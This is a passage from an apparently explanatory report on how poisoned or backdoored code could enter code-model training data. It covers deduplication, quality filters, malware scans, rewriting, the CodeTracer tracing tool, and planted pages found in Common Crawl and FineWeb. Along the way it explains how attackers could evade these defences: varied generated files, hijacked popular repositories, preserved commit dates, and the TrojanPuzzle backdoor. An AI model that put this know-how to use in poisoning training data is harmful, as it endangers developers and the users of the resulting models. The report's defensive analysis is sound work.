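The developer could also wait before using the code it collects, as Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia. They suggested holding each copy for a fixed period, then applying any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. They estimated that extending this period from five minutes to one day would raise the share of bad edits reversed from 50% to 90%. For code, a developer could check the repositories again just before training and drop any that GitHub had removed, or any files whose owners had reversed a suspicious change.

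Waiting to check again for deleted repositories need not make the model less up to date, because there is often already a delay after the snapshot. BigCode accepted opt-out requests until 20 November 2023, 75 days after its snapshot. It also scanned the files using malware signatures published up to 16 November, so the scan could detect some threats that researchers had identified since September. BigCode could have checked again for deleted repositories during the same period.

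Such a check would also remove a lot of harmless code, since people delete repositories for many reasons. More seriously, it only works if somebody has noticed the poison. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that delays don't help against changes that look valid to a human reviewer, and a subtly insecure function in a working program would probably look valid.

### Commit dates

Filtering code by age is reliable only if the dates are accurate. In Git, the system GitHub uses to track changes, the date on a commit comes from the programmer's own computer, and the programmer can change it. The PolinRider malware kept the original dates when it rewrote its victims' commits. A filter that accepted only commits from before 2024 would therefore accept a file altered in 2026 if the attacker had kept the old date. Commit dates can also affect which copy of a file survives near-deduplication, because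 BigCode used the latest date as a tiebreaker.

Dates recorded by someone other than the repository's owner are more reliable. According to *World of Code* (2020), GHArchive, the public log of GitHub activity, has collected new events every hour since 12 February 2011. A developer could compare a commit's date with the time GitHub recorded its upload, and a large difference would justify a closer look. It wouldn't prove an attack, since programmers sometimes work offline or move old projects to GitHub. The log also doesn't contain the files, so it can't show what an upload changed.

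Old snapshots are better evidence of a file's age than commit dates because they preserve the file's contents. If a file's hash appears in The Stack v2, that exact file existed by September 2023, whatever date its commit now carries. A file's absence from an old snapshot is less informative. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) used three snapshots of World of Code, a research collection of public repositories, from December 2024, October 2025 and April 2026. Each snapshot added both new repositories and older ones that the collection had only just discovered, so a file that first appeared in April 2026 could have been online for years.

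## What deduplication removes

Deduplication can remove a poisoned file from the corpus, even after a crawler has copied it, if it looks too much like another file. Public code is very repetitive because programmers fork projects and paste files between repositories. Model developers remove much of this repetition because it wastes computing time and because models usually perform better without it. An attacker who publishes a hundred copies of a file therefore can't expect a model to train on all of them.

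### Exact copies

Exact deduplication keeps one file from each group of files with the same cryptographic hash. *OpenCoder* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that nearly 75% of its files were exact duplicates and attributed this to forking and copy-pasting.

Exact matching misses files that differ even slightly. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, studied the full histories of 306 randomly chosen repositories and found that it removed none of the edited versions of a file, even though most edits change only a few lines.

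### How software finds near-duplicates

Comparing every pair among billions of files would take far too long, so most pipelines use two shortcuts, MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which describes a multilingual text dataset, lays out much the same steps that code pipelines follow.

The software first cuts each file into overlapping runs of tokens, usually five at a time. Tokens 1 to 5 make the first run, tokens 2 to 6 the second, and so on. These runs are called 5-grams. The Jaccard similarity of two files, *s*, compares their sets of 5-grams:

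s = (number of 5-grams in both files) / (number of 5-grams in either file)

Suppose a file has 200 tokens and all 196 of its 5-grams are distinct. Changing one token in the middle changes five of them. The old and new versions then share 191 out of 201 distinct 5-grams, so *s* is 0.95.

MinHash estimates this similarity without comparing the full sets. A hash function turns every 5-gram into an effectively random number, and the software keeps only the smallest number for each file. Each distinct 5-gram in the two files is equally likely to have the smallest number overall, and the files have the same minimum only if the 5-gram with that number is in both, which has probability *s*. Repeating this with a few hundred hash functions gives each file a list of numbers called a signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates *s*.

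Locality-sensitive hashing then finds signatures that are likely to be similar. It divides each signature into bands and treats two files as a possible match if all the numbers in at least one band agree:

P(match) = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

Here *s* is the Jaccard similarity, *r* is the number of values in each band, and *b* is the number of bands. A given band agrees completely with probability s^r, so the probability that none of the *b* bands does is (1 − s^r)^b.

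*UltraData-Code* divides 255 hash functions into 17 bands of 15. If one matching band is enough, two files with a similarity of 0.9 have a 98% chance of matching, and two files with a similarity of 0.7 have about an 8% chance. The pipeline sets the required number of matching bands separately for each file extension, and requiring more than one would make matches rarer.

Huang and colleagues report different settings, 16 bands of 128 rows, which would match files with a similarity of 0.9 only about 0.002% of the time. Even at 0.98, the probability would be about 71%. If they reported those two numbers in the right order, their near-deduplication catches little except nearly identical files.

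Some pipelines check possible matches again. *Granite Code Models* (2024) describes measuring the Jaccard similarity of files in the same group and removing duplicates at a threshold of 0.7. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes a check based on edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one file into the other. These checks reduce false matches but can't recover a pair that the earlier step missed.

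Many pipelines then link the matches into groups. If file A matches B and B matches C, all three belong to the same group, even if A and C are less alike. This makes a long series of slightly different copies easier to remove. Most pipelines keep one file from each group, though *aiXcoder-7B* (2024) describes keeping enough files that every file in the group resembles at least one that was kept.

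### How much code corpora lose

| Files | Step | Share removed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder's GitHub files | Exact | Nearly 75% of files were duplicates | Huang and colleagues |
| OpenCoder's GitHub files | Near | 6% of file volume | Huang and colleagues |
| The Stack v2 | Near | 52% of bytes | BigCode |
| UltraData-Code | Near | 40% of files | *UltraData-Code* |
| Beam's web pages containing code | Near | 51.8% of tokens | *Beam Model Technical Report* |
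| 31 large repositories | Near | 16.5% of bytes | Chopra |

These shares depend on what the developers collected and how strictly they compared the files. According to Chopra, The Stack's developers compared single tokens in the first version and used a similarity threshold of 0.85. SantaCoder's team switched to 5-grams and a threshold of 0.7, which removed another 16–20% of files, and StarCoder2's team kept those settings.

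UltraData-Code's pipeline removed roughly 2.7 billion of the 6.6 billion files that entered deduplication, or 40%. That share understates how repetitive the files were, because the pipeline keeps about half of each group of near-duplicates instead of one file. Since it never removes more than half of a group, at least 5.3 billion files, or 80%, must have had a near-duplicate.

### Copies and clones

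Suppose an attacker puts the same poisoned file in 100 repositories. Exact deduplication reduces the poison count from 100 to one. If the copies differ slightly, near-deduplication usually has the same effect, though UltraData-Code's rule would keep about 50. Forks by other people don't help the attacker either, since they contain the same files. Extra copies are mainly useful if GitHub deletes some of the repositories before the crawl, because a single remaining one can still supply the file.

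An attacker could clone a popular project, poison one of its files, and publish the result under another name. Deduplication would probably group the altered file with the original, so whether the poisoned file reaches the training data would depend on which of the two the pipeline keeps.

| Pipeline | Which file it keeps | Likely result for the altered clone |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 | More stars and forks, then latest commit | Removed |
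| OpenCoder | Most stars and latest commit | Removed if it matches the original |
| UltraData-Code | About half the group, ranked by stars and then by repository creation time | Removed if the group has only two files; uncertain in a larger one |
| BigCode's released script | Whichever file came first in the input | Depends on the input order |
| Beam, near-duplicates | Ranked by source, quality and fixed tie-breakers | Uncertain |

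Lozhkov and colleagues chose StarCoder2's rule so that files from the same repository would stay together, but it also protects popular projects from altered clones. An attacker would need enough fake stars to overtake the original, which is much harder if the project is famous. Chopra describes the software that produced The Stack v2 as comparing duplicate files by licence, then stars, forks and date, so stars would decide the outcome only if the two files' licences ranked equally.

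Developers who reuse BigCode's code don't necessarily get this protection. The project also released a simpler script that ignores stars, and Chopra found that datatrove, a widely used data-processing library from Hugging Face, keeps an arbitrary member of each group. If that choice were random, an altered clone grouped only with its clean original would have a 50% chance of being kept.

Among exact copies, Beam's pipeline prefers the one from the repository with more stars and forks, but this can't keep poison out because the copies contain the same code. An altered clone is only a near-duplicate of the original. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes ranking near-duplicates by source, document quality and fixed tie-breakers, and doesn't list stars among the criteria. If all GitHub files have the same source priority, the ranking would next depend on quality, and a subtly altered file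 might score as well as the original. Source priority would help more if the poisoned copy came from a less trusted source, such as an ordinary web page.

Source rankings can also favour poisoned files. *Zyda* (2024), which combines several existing datasets, prioritises StarCoder's data because Zyda's makers expected the code there to be of the highest quality. If a poisoned file had already entered StarCoder's data, deduplication would therefore keep it and remove a clean near-duplicate from another dataset.

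Deduplication rules that keep the most popular copy help an attacker who hijacks the original project. The poisoned version keeps the project's stars, so the pipeline would keep it and discard clean copies in less popular forks. This makes a hijacked repository more valuable to an attacker than a clone.

Poisoned versions can also accumulate in corpora built from project histories. If malicious lines stay in a file while programmers edit other parts, exact deduplication treats each later version as a new file. In 12 established Python projects, Chopra found that a real bug fix survived in a median of 18 later versions of the files it changed. Unnoticed poison could last similarly, although Chopra did not plant any to test this.

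Near-deduplication would remove most of those versions, but it might keep an outdated one. When Chopra ran BigCode's script on versions in an order unrelated to their dates, it kept the current version of only 40–52% of files. A poisoned version could therefore remain in the training data after the project's owner had fixed the file. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised the share to 94%.

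### Comparing whole repositories

Some developers deduplicate whole repositories instead of individual files. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) describes joining all the code in each repository into one long text before near-deduplication. The aim was to preserve the structure of projects, which can break if a pipeline removes some of their files.

Deduplication that compares whole repositories is much weaker against copies of a single file. If 100 repositories, each with 50 files of equal length, have only the poisoned file in common, any two of them share one file out of 99. That is a similarity of about 0.01, so all 100 copies would survive. Comparing individual files would leave only one copy.

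A clone is easier to detect. If an attacker changes one file in a 50-file project, the clone and the original share 49 of their 51 distinct files, a similarity of about 0.96. The pipeline would probably keep only one of the two repositories.

Huang and colleagues tested deduplication by repository and by file. Repository-level deduplication kept almost three times as many tokens, but file-level deduplication produced better models. Developers therefore have a reason unrelated to security to choose file-level deduplication, which also removes more copied poison.

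### Deduplication and published attacks

The poison sets in research papers can contain many near-copies of the same file. In *Covertly Poisoning Code-Suggestion Models*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) introduced TrojanPuzzle, an attack that leaves part of the payload out of the poisoned files. The model has to learn to copy the missing part from elsewhere in the programmer's code. To teach this, the team made 16 versions of each of ten Python files, with different random text in place of the missing part. The resulting 160 poisoned files made up 0.2% of the 80,000 files used for fine-tuning.

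The team removed duplicates from its ordinary code before adding the 160 poison files, and does not describe deduplicating the combined set. The attack's success rates therefore come from models trained on all 160.

Near-deduplication would probably have reduced the 160 files to about ten. Suppose each version has 500 tokens and the random text is a single token that appears in two places. Any two versions of the same file would differ in at most ten of their 496 5-grams, so their similarity would be at least 0.96. They would almost certainly match with UltraData-Code's bands.

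Even those ten might not survive deduplication on a real corpus. The team made its poisoned files from code in public repositories, so each would still closely resemble its source. The experiment kept the source repositories separate from the ordinary training data, but a large GitHub crawl would probably include them. A deduplication rule that favours files from repositories with more stars would then tend to keep the clean originals.

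Aghakhani and colleagues also tested two simpler attacks, including one based on work by Schuster and colleagues. For a fair comparison, they made 16 identical copies of each poisoned file, so exact deduplication alone would have cut each set from 160 files to ten. As they describe Schuster's original attack, each poisoned file comes from a different real file. Those files wouldn't necessarily resemble each other, but each would still have the same problem as an altered clone.

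Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that a defender could filter out their near-duplicates. They argue that an attacker could evade the filter by making the files less similar, but they tested neither the filter nor the workaround. They add that a real attacker might do better with more source files than with repeated copies.

### Files that share only a short pattern

Deduplication has little effect on poisoned files written separately. Suppose two 500-token files share only a 20-token passage containing the trigger and payload. They have 16 of their 976 distinct 5-grams in common, a similarity of about 0.016. The near-deduplication settings described above would almost never match them, so a hundred such files could all remain in the corpus.

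Some pipelines look for repeated passages inside files. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) searched for identical runs of at least 50 tokens, so it would miss a repeated passage of only 20 tokens. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tested a method for removing repeated passages from 562 billion tokens of web pages containing code. Such methods could catch a long payload that an attacker repeats word for word.

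Deduplicating much shorter passages would remove a lot of harmless code. Chopra cites earlier research showing that code is largely redundant at the scale of one to seven lines. Programmers constantly repeat import statements, loops and standard function calls, and a model needs examples of these from many different programs.

Deduplication therefore limits the benefit of repeating a file, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can produce many different ones. Writing different files used to take a lot of human work, and language models have made it much easier. *UltraData-Code* used models to turn existing code into about 150 billion tokens of programming exercises. Three hundred poisoned files of 1,000 tokens each would take only 300,000 tokens, or 1/500,000 of that amount.

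Poison Fountain, the service mentioned earlier, already supplies automatically generated flawed code. Zhang and colleagues found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its samples. But teaching a model a backdoor requires many files that connect a particular trigger with a particular payload. An attacker would have to keep that connection consistent while varying the rest of the code, and files generated from similar instructions might still resemble each other. TrojanPuzzle provides little evidence about how difficult it is to produce such varied files, because its 160 files came from only ten originals.

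## What quality filters, security scans and rewriting remove

Poisoned files that an attacker writes separately can pass deduplication, but they must still pass the developer's other filters. Most filters measure a file's form, such as the length of its lines, because software can do this for hundreds of millions of files with little computation. Some newer pipelines also have a language model grade or rewrite the code. Developers adopted most of these steps to train better models, not to keep attackers out.

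### Rules about length, characters and syntax

The filtering rules for The Stack v2 are fairly typical. Lozhkov and colleagues removed all files with more than 100,000 lines. In most languages, they also removed files whose lines averaged more than 100 characters, files with any line longer than 1,000 characters, and files in which letters made up less than 25% of the characters.

BigCode developed these rules to find data files and machine output. According to *StarCoder* (2023), which describes the project's earlier model, BigCode added the rule about letters because some MATLAB files stored large tables of numbers. The rules for JSON and YAML files, which often hold data, removed about 20% of the files but 90% of the volume, so they mainly caught very large files. A poisoned file that looks like an ordinary program has none of these features. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining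 Data Selection* (2026) similarly says that rule-based filters in general often fail to detect whether content is coherent.

Several newer pipelines reuse the filters that Huang and colleagues published with OpenCoder. *daVinci-LLM* describes running them on both its own GitHub crawl and code from NVIDIA. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes a relaxed version that counts how many rules each file breaks. The team found that keeping only files with no violations removed too much of the corpus, while using no filter left too much noise. Developers therefore have a reason to keep some files that break the rules.

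A syntax check uses a parser, a program that tests whether code follows the grammar of its language. *CodeAlchemy* (2026), which describes a method for rewriting code on a large scale, reports that SwallowCode and Seed-Coder filtered files this way. *CodeAlchemy* itself marked syntax errors but kept the files, because the parser wrongly flagged too many in SQL, C, C++ and C#. BigCode dropped notebooks with syntax errors from its Kaggle collection, but its published rules for ordinary repository files include no such check. Syntax checks are unlikely to stop an attacker, because poisoned code has to be valid anyway for a programmer to accept it as a suggestion.

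### Malware scans

The clearest security measure in BigCode's pipeline is an antivirus scan with ClamAV, an open-source scanner. Lozhkov and colleagues report that the scan removed 59,442 of 654 million files, or 0.009%.

ClamAV compares files with signatures of known threats. *Automatically Mining Program Build Information via Signature Matching* (2013) explains that a signature can be the hash of an entire file, a string of bytes, or a pattern with gaps. The most complex signatures are small programs that can run any test their author writes.

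Such a scan could catch the password-stealing code that hackers added to thousands of repositories in 2026, once somebody had analysed it and published a signature. It would rarely catch code that is merely insecure, such as a web request that skips a security check, because such code isn't malware and a newly written example has no signature. The low removal rate is therefore a poor measure of how much poisoned code the corpus contained.

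### Testing the StarCoder2 filters on flawed code

Zhang and colleagues used deliberately flawed output from Poison Fountain to test whether a code pipeline removes bad code. They collected 2,000 responses in August 2026, of which 1,003 were code and 968 were text. They excluded the other 29, which were mixed or unreadable.

They then ran the code through a reproduction of the StarCoder2 pipeline. For comparison, they used 2,000 unfiltered files from 104 GitHub repositories in eight programming languages, and 2,000 files from The Stack, which had been through BigCode's earlier filters.

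| Source of the code | Files tested | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 1,003 | 93.6% |
| Unfiltered GitHub files | 2,000 | 95.0% |
| The Stack | 2,000 | 95.3% |

The difference between Poison Fountain and GitHub could be due to chance. Treating each file as an independent sample gives a 95% confidence interval from 3.2 points lower for Poison Fountain to 0.4 points higher.

The 66.5% defect rate comes from an audit in which three team members read 164 of the code files and 158 of the texts. By majority vote, 109 of the 164 code files had at least one defect. The readers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). Among the audited files that survived the filters, 65.2% were defective, so filtering hardly changed the proportion. The audit covered only Poison Fountain's output, so it doesn't show how much worse that output is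 than ordinary GitHub code.

Poison Fountain's flaws also differ from file to file and have no common trigger, so they aren't a backdoor. To test a known backdoor attack, the team used 180 poisoned files from TrojanPuzzle, each paired with its clean original. The poisoned files passed the curation pipeline at a rate 0 to 3.3 percentage points lower than the originals did. The files came in three variants of 60 pairs each, so a gap of 3.3 points is two files.

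The TrojanPuzzle comparison shows that the poison itself has little effect on whether the filters remove a file. It doesn't show that a full set of TrojanPuzzle files would survive, because near-deduplication could remove most of the poisoned files and most of the originals at similar rates.

The team didn't test any company's private pipeline or train a model on the code it collected, so its results don't show whether the surviving files would change a model's behaviour. It also assumed that someone had already put the code in public repositories. The GitHub files came from repositories with 5 to 500 stars, and repositories with no stars may contain messier code. The reproduction left out BigCode's malware scan, but that scan removed only 0.009% of files, so including it would probably have made little difference.

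Even so, the result is good evidence about the public StarCoder2 rules. Varied files that look like normal code probably have a better than 90% chance of passing them. The 93.6% figure already includes near-deduplication, but 98% of the responses the team collected were unique, so an attacker who published many similar files would do worse.

Filters for web text removed far more of Poison Fountain's prose, though not because of its errors. Only 13.0% survived the pipeline for FineWeb, a large public dataset of web pages. A rule that requires most words to contain a letter caused 97.2% of the removals. The same rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate.

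### Classifiers and language-model graders

A developer can replace fixed rules with a model that judges quality. One simple method drops files with high perplexity, a measure that is low when a language model predicts the text well. This can catch an unusual trigger word. When Zhang and colleagues tested film reviews that contained a rare word as a trigger, a perplexity filter lowered the reviews' survival rate by 3.4 points. The same filter would favour Poison Fountain's prose, which had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb.

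Other pipelines train a classifier on examples of good and bad documents. The team tried one that rates web pages for educational value, and it gave Poison Fountain's text a slightly higher average score than FineWeb's. Another classifier, from the DCLM-baseline dataset, scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above its threshold, but only 11.2% of real English web pages. These classifiers were built for text, so the figures don't apply directly to code, but they show that a model trained to recognise good writing can score polished text with false content above real web pages.

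Developers increasingly use language models to score code. *CodeAlchemy* used a model with 20 billion parameters to grade files from 0 to 10. Running it on every file would have been slow, so the team trained a model with 360 million parameters to imitate its scores. The average score was below 5 in most programming languages, even though the files came from a dataset of educational code. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a paper on a mid-sized language model, reports keeping rewritten code only if it scored above 7.

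A high threshold like that would remove a lot of badly written poison. It would be less effective against a clear, well-documented program with one insecure line, unless the grader detected that line. Zhang and colleagues tested how well language models detect defects by giving six of them the same instructions as their human reviewers. The models' agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.16 to 0.57. Three models flagged about the right number of defective documents, but not the same ones as the humans. All six underreported broken logic and misuse of real functions, which a reader can often spot only by following the whole program.

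That test included text as well as code, and it didn't include the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A stronger model would probably do better, but a developer with hundreds of millions of files would have to pay to run it on every one. That cost pushes developers toward cheaper models, such as the 360-million-parameter substitute CodeAlchemy used.

### Rewriting code before training

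A developer can have a language model improve mediocre code instead of discarding it. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026), a review of quality problems in code models, notes that SwallowCode's team got larger gains on tests of short programming tasks from rewriting than from filtering by score. Developers therefore have a good reason to rewrite code even if they aren't worried about poisoning.

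Rewriting doesn't necessarily reach every file. *CodeAlchemy* describes rewriting 45.7 million files into 112 billion tokens, but the team limited this step to files that scored 4 to 6 because of its computing budget. A poisoned file with a score of 8 wouldn't have been rewritten. In *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, the rewritten code seems to have been added to the cleaned GitHub files, some of which were its source. If the developer trains on both versions, rewriting can't remove the poison in the original.

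Graf and colleagues measured how rewriting affects poison in web text. They inserted several kinds of poison into web pages that had passed quality filters, then split each page into paragraphs of up to 225 words. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. They then checked whether the poison remained, using text searches for some kinds and another language model for the rest.

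| Poison | What the team looked for | Share of documents that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled answers after a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | Word-for-word repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answers after a trigger | Content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claims that one company or product is better than another | Claim | 65.3% |

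Rewriting removed nearly all of the artificial strings but kept about two-thirds of the claims. The harmful answers are the most informative case for backdoors, because rewriting kept most of their content but usually removed the trigger. A model trained on the rewritten pages might still learn the harmful content, but it would have few examples linking it to the trigger.

The percentages for web text can't substitute for a measurement on code, where rewriting could remove more of the poison or less. A rewriting model may be less likely to remove a trigger made of ordinary code than one that is a meaningless string. If the developer tells the model to preserve what the program does, it may also keep an insecure setting. A model asked to improve the code might instead replace that setting with a safe one. To measure the effect, researchers could plant known triggers and payloads in code, rewrite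 the files as CodeAlchemy does, and count the files that still contain both.

### Checking what the code does

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers check the functions a file imports and how the program behaves. This is sensible given that some filters measure only form, but simple versions work poorly. The checking software couldn't find imports in 3.0% of Poison Fountain's files, compared with 10.0% of files in The Stack. A filter that dropped files with unresolved imports would therefore remove legitimate code more often than Poison Fountain's flawed code.

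The team also tried to detect invented function names by comparing them with names from half of The Stack. This wrongly flagged 61.5% of the genuine names in the other half, because many real names are rare and a list built from one sample of code misses many of them.

Running a program and testing its output would catch some broken logic, but it would be less useful against a backdoor whose payload is working but insecure code. For example, a program that connects to a website without checking its security certificate still downloads the page correctly, so it would pass an ordinary test.

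Vulnerability scanners look for insecure code directly. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL, a scanner that examines code without running it, on eight published poisoning attacks. CodeQL missed between 47% and 100% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack, and missed all of them in four of the eight. Some of the attacks disguise the insecure code, while others put it in non-executable parts of the file, which such tools don't examine. A language model asked to find the poison missed between 62% and 89% of the poisoned files. These figures come from one type of vulnerability, and a new attack could be harder to detect than these published ones.

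Developers of code models could also judge the source instead of the code. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to web pages where anyone can post without logging in, and treating content that appears between two crawls as riskier. Developers could treat new accounts and recently changed files similarly. This would make a mass upload harder, but a hijacked project would keep its good reputation, and the filter would also count against the many honest programmers with new accounts. Zhang and colleagues add that people who run poisoning services often announce them in public, so developers could block the addresses they disclose. That helps against activists who want publicity, but not against covert attackers.

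### Why false positives are expensive

A scanner that is right about nearly every clean file can still produce a list made up almost entirely of clean files, because poison is so rare. The share of flagged files that are really poisoned is:

share poisoned = (P × d) / (P × d + C × f)

Here *P* is the number of poisoned files, *d* is the share of them the scanner detects, *C* is the number of clean files, and *f* is the share of clean files it wrongly flags.

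Suppose 100 of the 528.4 million files in StarCoder2's 32 main languages are poisoned, and a scanner finds half of them but wrongly flags one clean file in a thousand. It would flag about 528,400 clean files and 50 poisoned ones, so about one flagged file in 10,600 would be poisoned. Reading all the flagged files at five minutes each would take about 44,000 hours.

The false positive rate could be much higher than one in a thousand, because honest programmers write insecure code too. If 1% of clean files contained the same insecure pattern as the poison, a scanner that recognised the pattern perfectly would flag about 5.3 million of them. Programmers would have written the pattern by mistake or for a legitimate reason, such as in a test program that never handles real data. These files may be indistinguishable from files that an attacker planted.

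A developer could delete every file flagged as insecure, without reading it or working out who wrote it. There is a strong case for this when the scanner flags 0.1% of a corpus, because losing so little data would probably do no harm and the model might learn to write safer code. The case weakens as the developer scans for more kinds of vulnerability and loses more ordinary examples of networking, database and web code. *Step 3.5 Flash* found that strict filtering removed too much. Deleting every flagged file would also leave the half of the poison that the scanner missed, and whether that is enough to create a backdoor depends on how many poisoned files it takes.

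### Tracing a backdoor after an attack

Gao and colleagues avoid most of this problem with CodeTracer, a system that searches the training files only after a user has reported a harmful suggestion. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, summarises the unsafe behaviour, leaving out details such as variable names. A smaller model compares the harmful code with each function in the training files and selects the 500 files with the closest matches. GPT-4.1 then checks those files for the same unsafe behaviour.

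The main tests of CodeTracer used 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle, which had seven versions of each. Across eight attacks and three types of vulnerability, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. The ten other tracing methods tested missed at least 17%, and usually more than half. Each case took CodeTracer about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

The detector wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files, a rate below 0.1%. Because there were only 20 poisoned files to find, more than half of the files it flagged were still clean. This is a small problem here, because someone can read 72 files in a day or simply delete them. Removing the flagged files from the training data cut the attack success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. The team doesn't say how many samples it drew per prompt.

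CodeTracer also worked when the dataset included 8 million clean files, missing at most 2% of the poisoned ones. The team then tried two attacks designed to fool it. CodeTracer missed 5% of the poisoned files when the attack padded the harmful functions with irrelevant code, and 2% when the attack added misleading comments. However, a single search can flag at most 500 files, so finding a larger set of poisoned files would require a wider search or several reports.

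Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that all three vulnerabilities in the tests are common in harmless code. A low false positive rate is therefore impressive only if enough of the clean files contained the same vulnerabilities. The article also notes that GPT-4.1 both wrote the summaries and judged the files, though Gao and colleagues got similar results with five other models on one of the vulnerabilities.

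CodeTracer's most serious limitation is that it works only if somebody notices and reports a bad suggestion. Programmers may accept an insecure line that works, which would leave the model's developer with nothing to trace. CodeTracer also depends on honest reports, since an attacker could invent one to get harmless files removed. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person review the reports.

All of the tests involved fine-tuning. StarCoder2's main languages account for 528.4 million files, 66 times as many as CodeTracer's largest test. After finding the poisoned files, a developer would still have to remove the backdoor from the model. Fine-tuning again without the flagged files is fairly cheap, but if the backdoor came from pretraining, the developer would have to repeat the most expensive stage of training or find another way to remove it.

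## Planted material found in real crawls and models

In CodeTracer's tests, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Evidence about material that other people have planted comes at four levels, each harder to establish than the last:

- Published: someone has put the material where a crawler could find it.
- Stored: a crawler has saved a copy.
- Included: a released training corpus contains it.
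- Learned: a model behaves differently because it trained on it.

A chatbot that repeats a planted claim doesn't necessarily reach the last level, because it may have retrieved the claim through a web search.

### Poison Fountain and Slopinator

Poison Fountain is a web service that generates flawed text and code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Zhang and colleagues date its release to December 2025. Futurism, citing The Register, reported that the project's members work for major US AI companies, although that claim comes from The Register's own source.

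Participating website owners set their servers to forward crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, which generates a new page each time. In one of its programs, a function writes an empty value when it has data and tries to write the data when it has none. One of its news stories describes a baseball game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that doesn't exist. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026, and each took effect without any work by the website owners.

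*Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds hidden links that lead to pages of this material. By default it also lists those pages in robots.txt, a file site owners use to tell crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. So only crawlers that ignore the file should receive the poison.

A separate program, not Poison Fountain itself, wraps poisoned code in ordinary-looking repositories and uploads them to GitHub. The program's project page, *Slopinator* (2026), has files dated 19 May 2026. It states that the aim is to destroy the next generation of AI models and that using the program breaks GitHub's terms of service.

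Zhang and colleagues didn't run Slopinator, because that would have meant creating accounts and publishing repositories. They searched 931,640 Reddit posts and counted two mentions of Slopinator and 64 of Poison Fountain. Neither their paper nor the project page gives the number of repositories Slopinator has produced, so even the lowest level of evidence is uncertain here.

Neither tool could have affected The Stack v3, whose crawl ended in August 2025, about four months before Poison Fountain's release. The absence of their output from that corpus therefore wouldn't show that newer crawls are clean.

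### What Common Crawl stored

Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use to build text datasets. Zhang and colleagues searched it for planted material because commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or keep. They collected 173 possible web addresses from Reddit posts and comments, then narrowed them to eight that people had publicly described as serving generated pages. They downloaded every copy that Common Crawl had saved from those addresses between January and June 2026 and checked the contents.

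| Source of the pages | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's homemade crawler trap | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

Only 14 of the 564 documents came from Poison Fountain (ten code and four text). The rest came from crawler traps (tarpits), which generate endless linked pages to waste a crawler's time. One such trap, Nepenthes, writes its pages with a Markov chain, which picks each word based on which words tend to follow one another in a sample text. This produces nonsense that sounds normal for a few words at a time. It might slightly degrade a model, but it doesn't teach the model any particular behaviour.

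All three sources belonged to the people who built the tools. One independent website that used Poison Fountain didn't appear in Common Crawl. The other four addresses had no planted pages in the archive for various reasons. One blocked AI crawlers, for example, and another returned only "too many requests" errors. The figures therefore don't show that Poison Fountain's plan to spread poison through many ordinary websites is working.

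The true number of planted pages in Common Crawl is higher than 564. Zhang and colleagues found another 4,353 distinct documents from two sites run by the developer of Iocaine, another crawler trap. They left these out of the total because no Reddit post in their data had disclosed the sites. Their method would also miss any website whose owner didn't disclose using such a tool.

### Web pages are not repositories

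Common Crawl copies web pages, whereas BigCode and Hugging Face built their code corpora from repositories. A crawler that only copies GitHub repositories would never visit Poison Fountain's website. So although 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code survived the StarCoder2 filters, this matters only if somebody uploads that code to public repositories, which Zhang and colleagues assumed but didn't observe.

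The web captures are still somewhat relevant to code models, because some developers also train on web pages that contain code, as Reflection did for Beam. All ten archived Poison Fountain code files also passed the StarCoder2 filters. But ten files with unrelated errors are very unlikely to noticeably affect a model.

There is better evidence that harmful files in general get copied from repositories. BigCode's antivirus scan removed files from The Stack v2 that had already been copied and stored. Some were probably false alarms or malware samples kept for research, and nothing suggests that anyone wrote them to influence a model.

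Researchers could test the repository route directly by publishing harmless files that contain unique strings, then searching for those strings in the next open corpus. They could measure the probability of inclusion, at least for that corpus, by using repositories of different ages and popularity.

### One page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues found only one planted document in a released training corpus, a Nepenthes page in FineWeb. Common Crawl, the source of FineWeb's documents, had captured 53 Nepenthes pages in four of its 2025 crawls. The team searched FineWeb's documents from two of those crawls, which accounted for 36 of the pages, and found one. FineWeb uses Common Crawl's archives only up to June 2025, so it is too old to contain anything from Poison Fountain.

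The match is convincing because the timestamps in FineWeb and Common Crawl agree to the second. One sentence on the page says that the Red Sox and the Dutch are outside the population of Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter still rated the page as English with 98.5% confidence.

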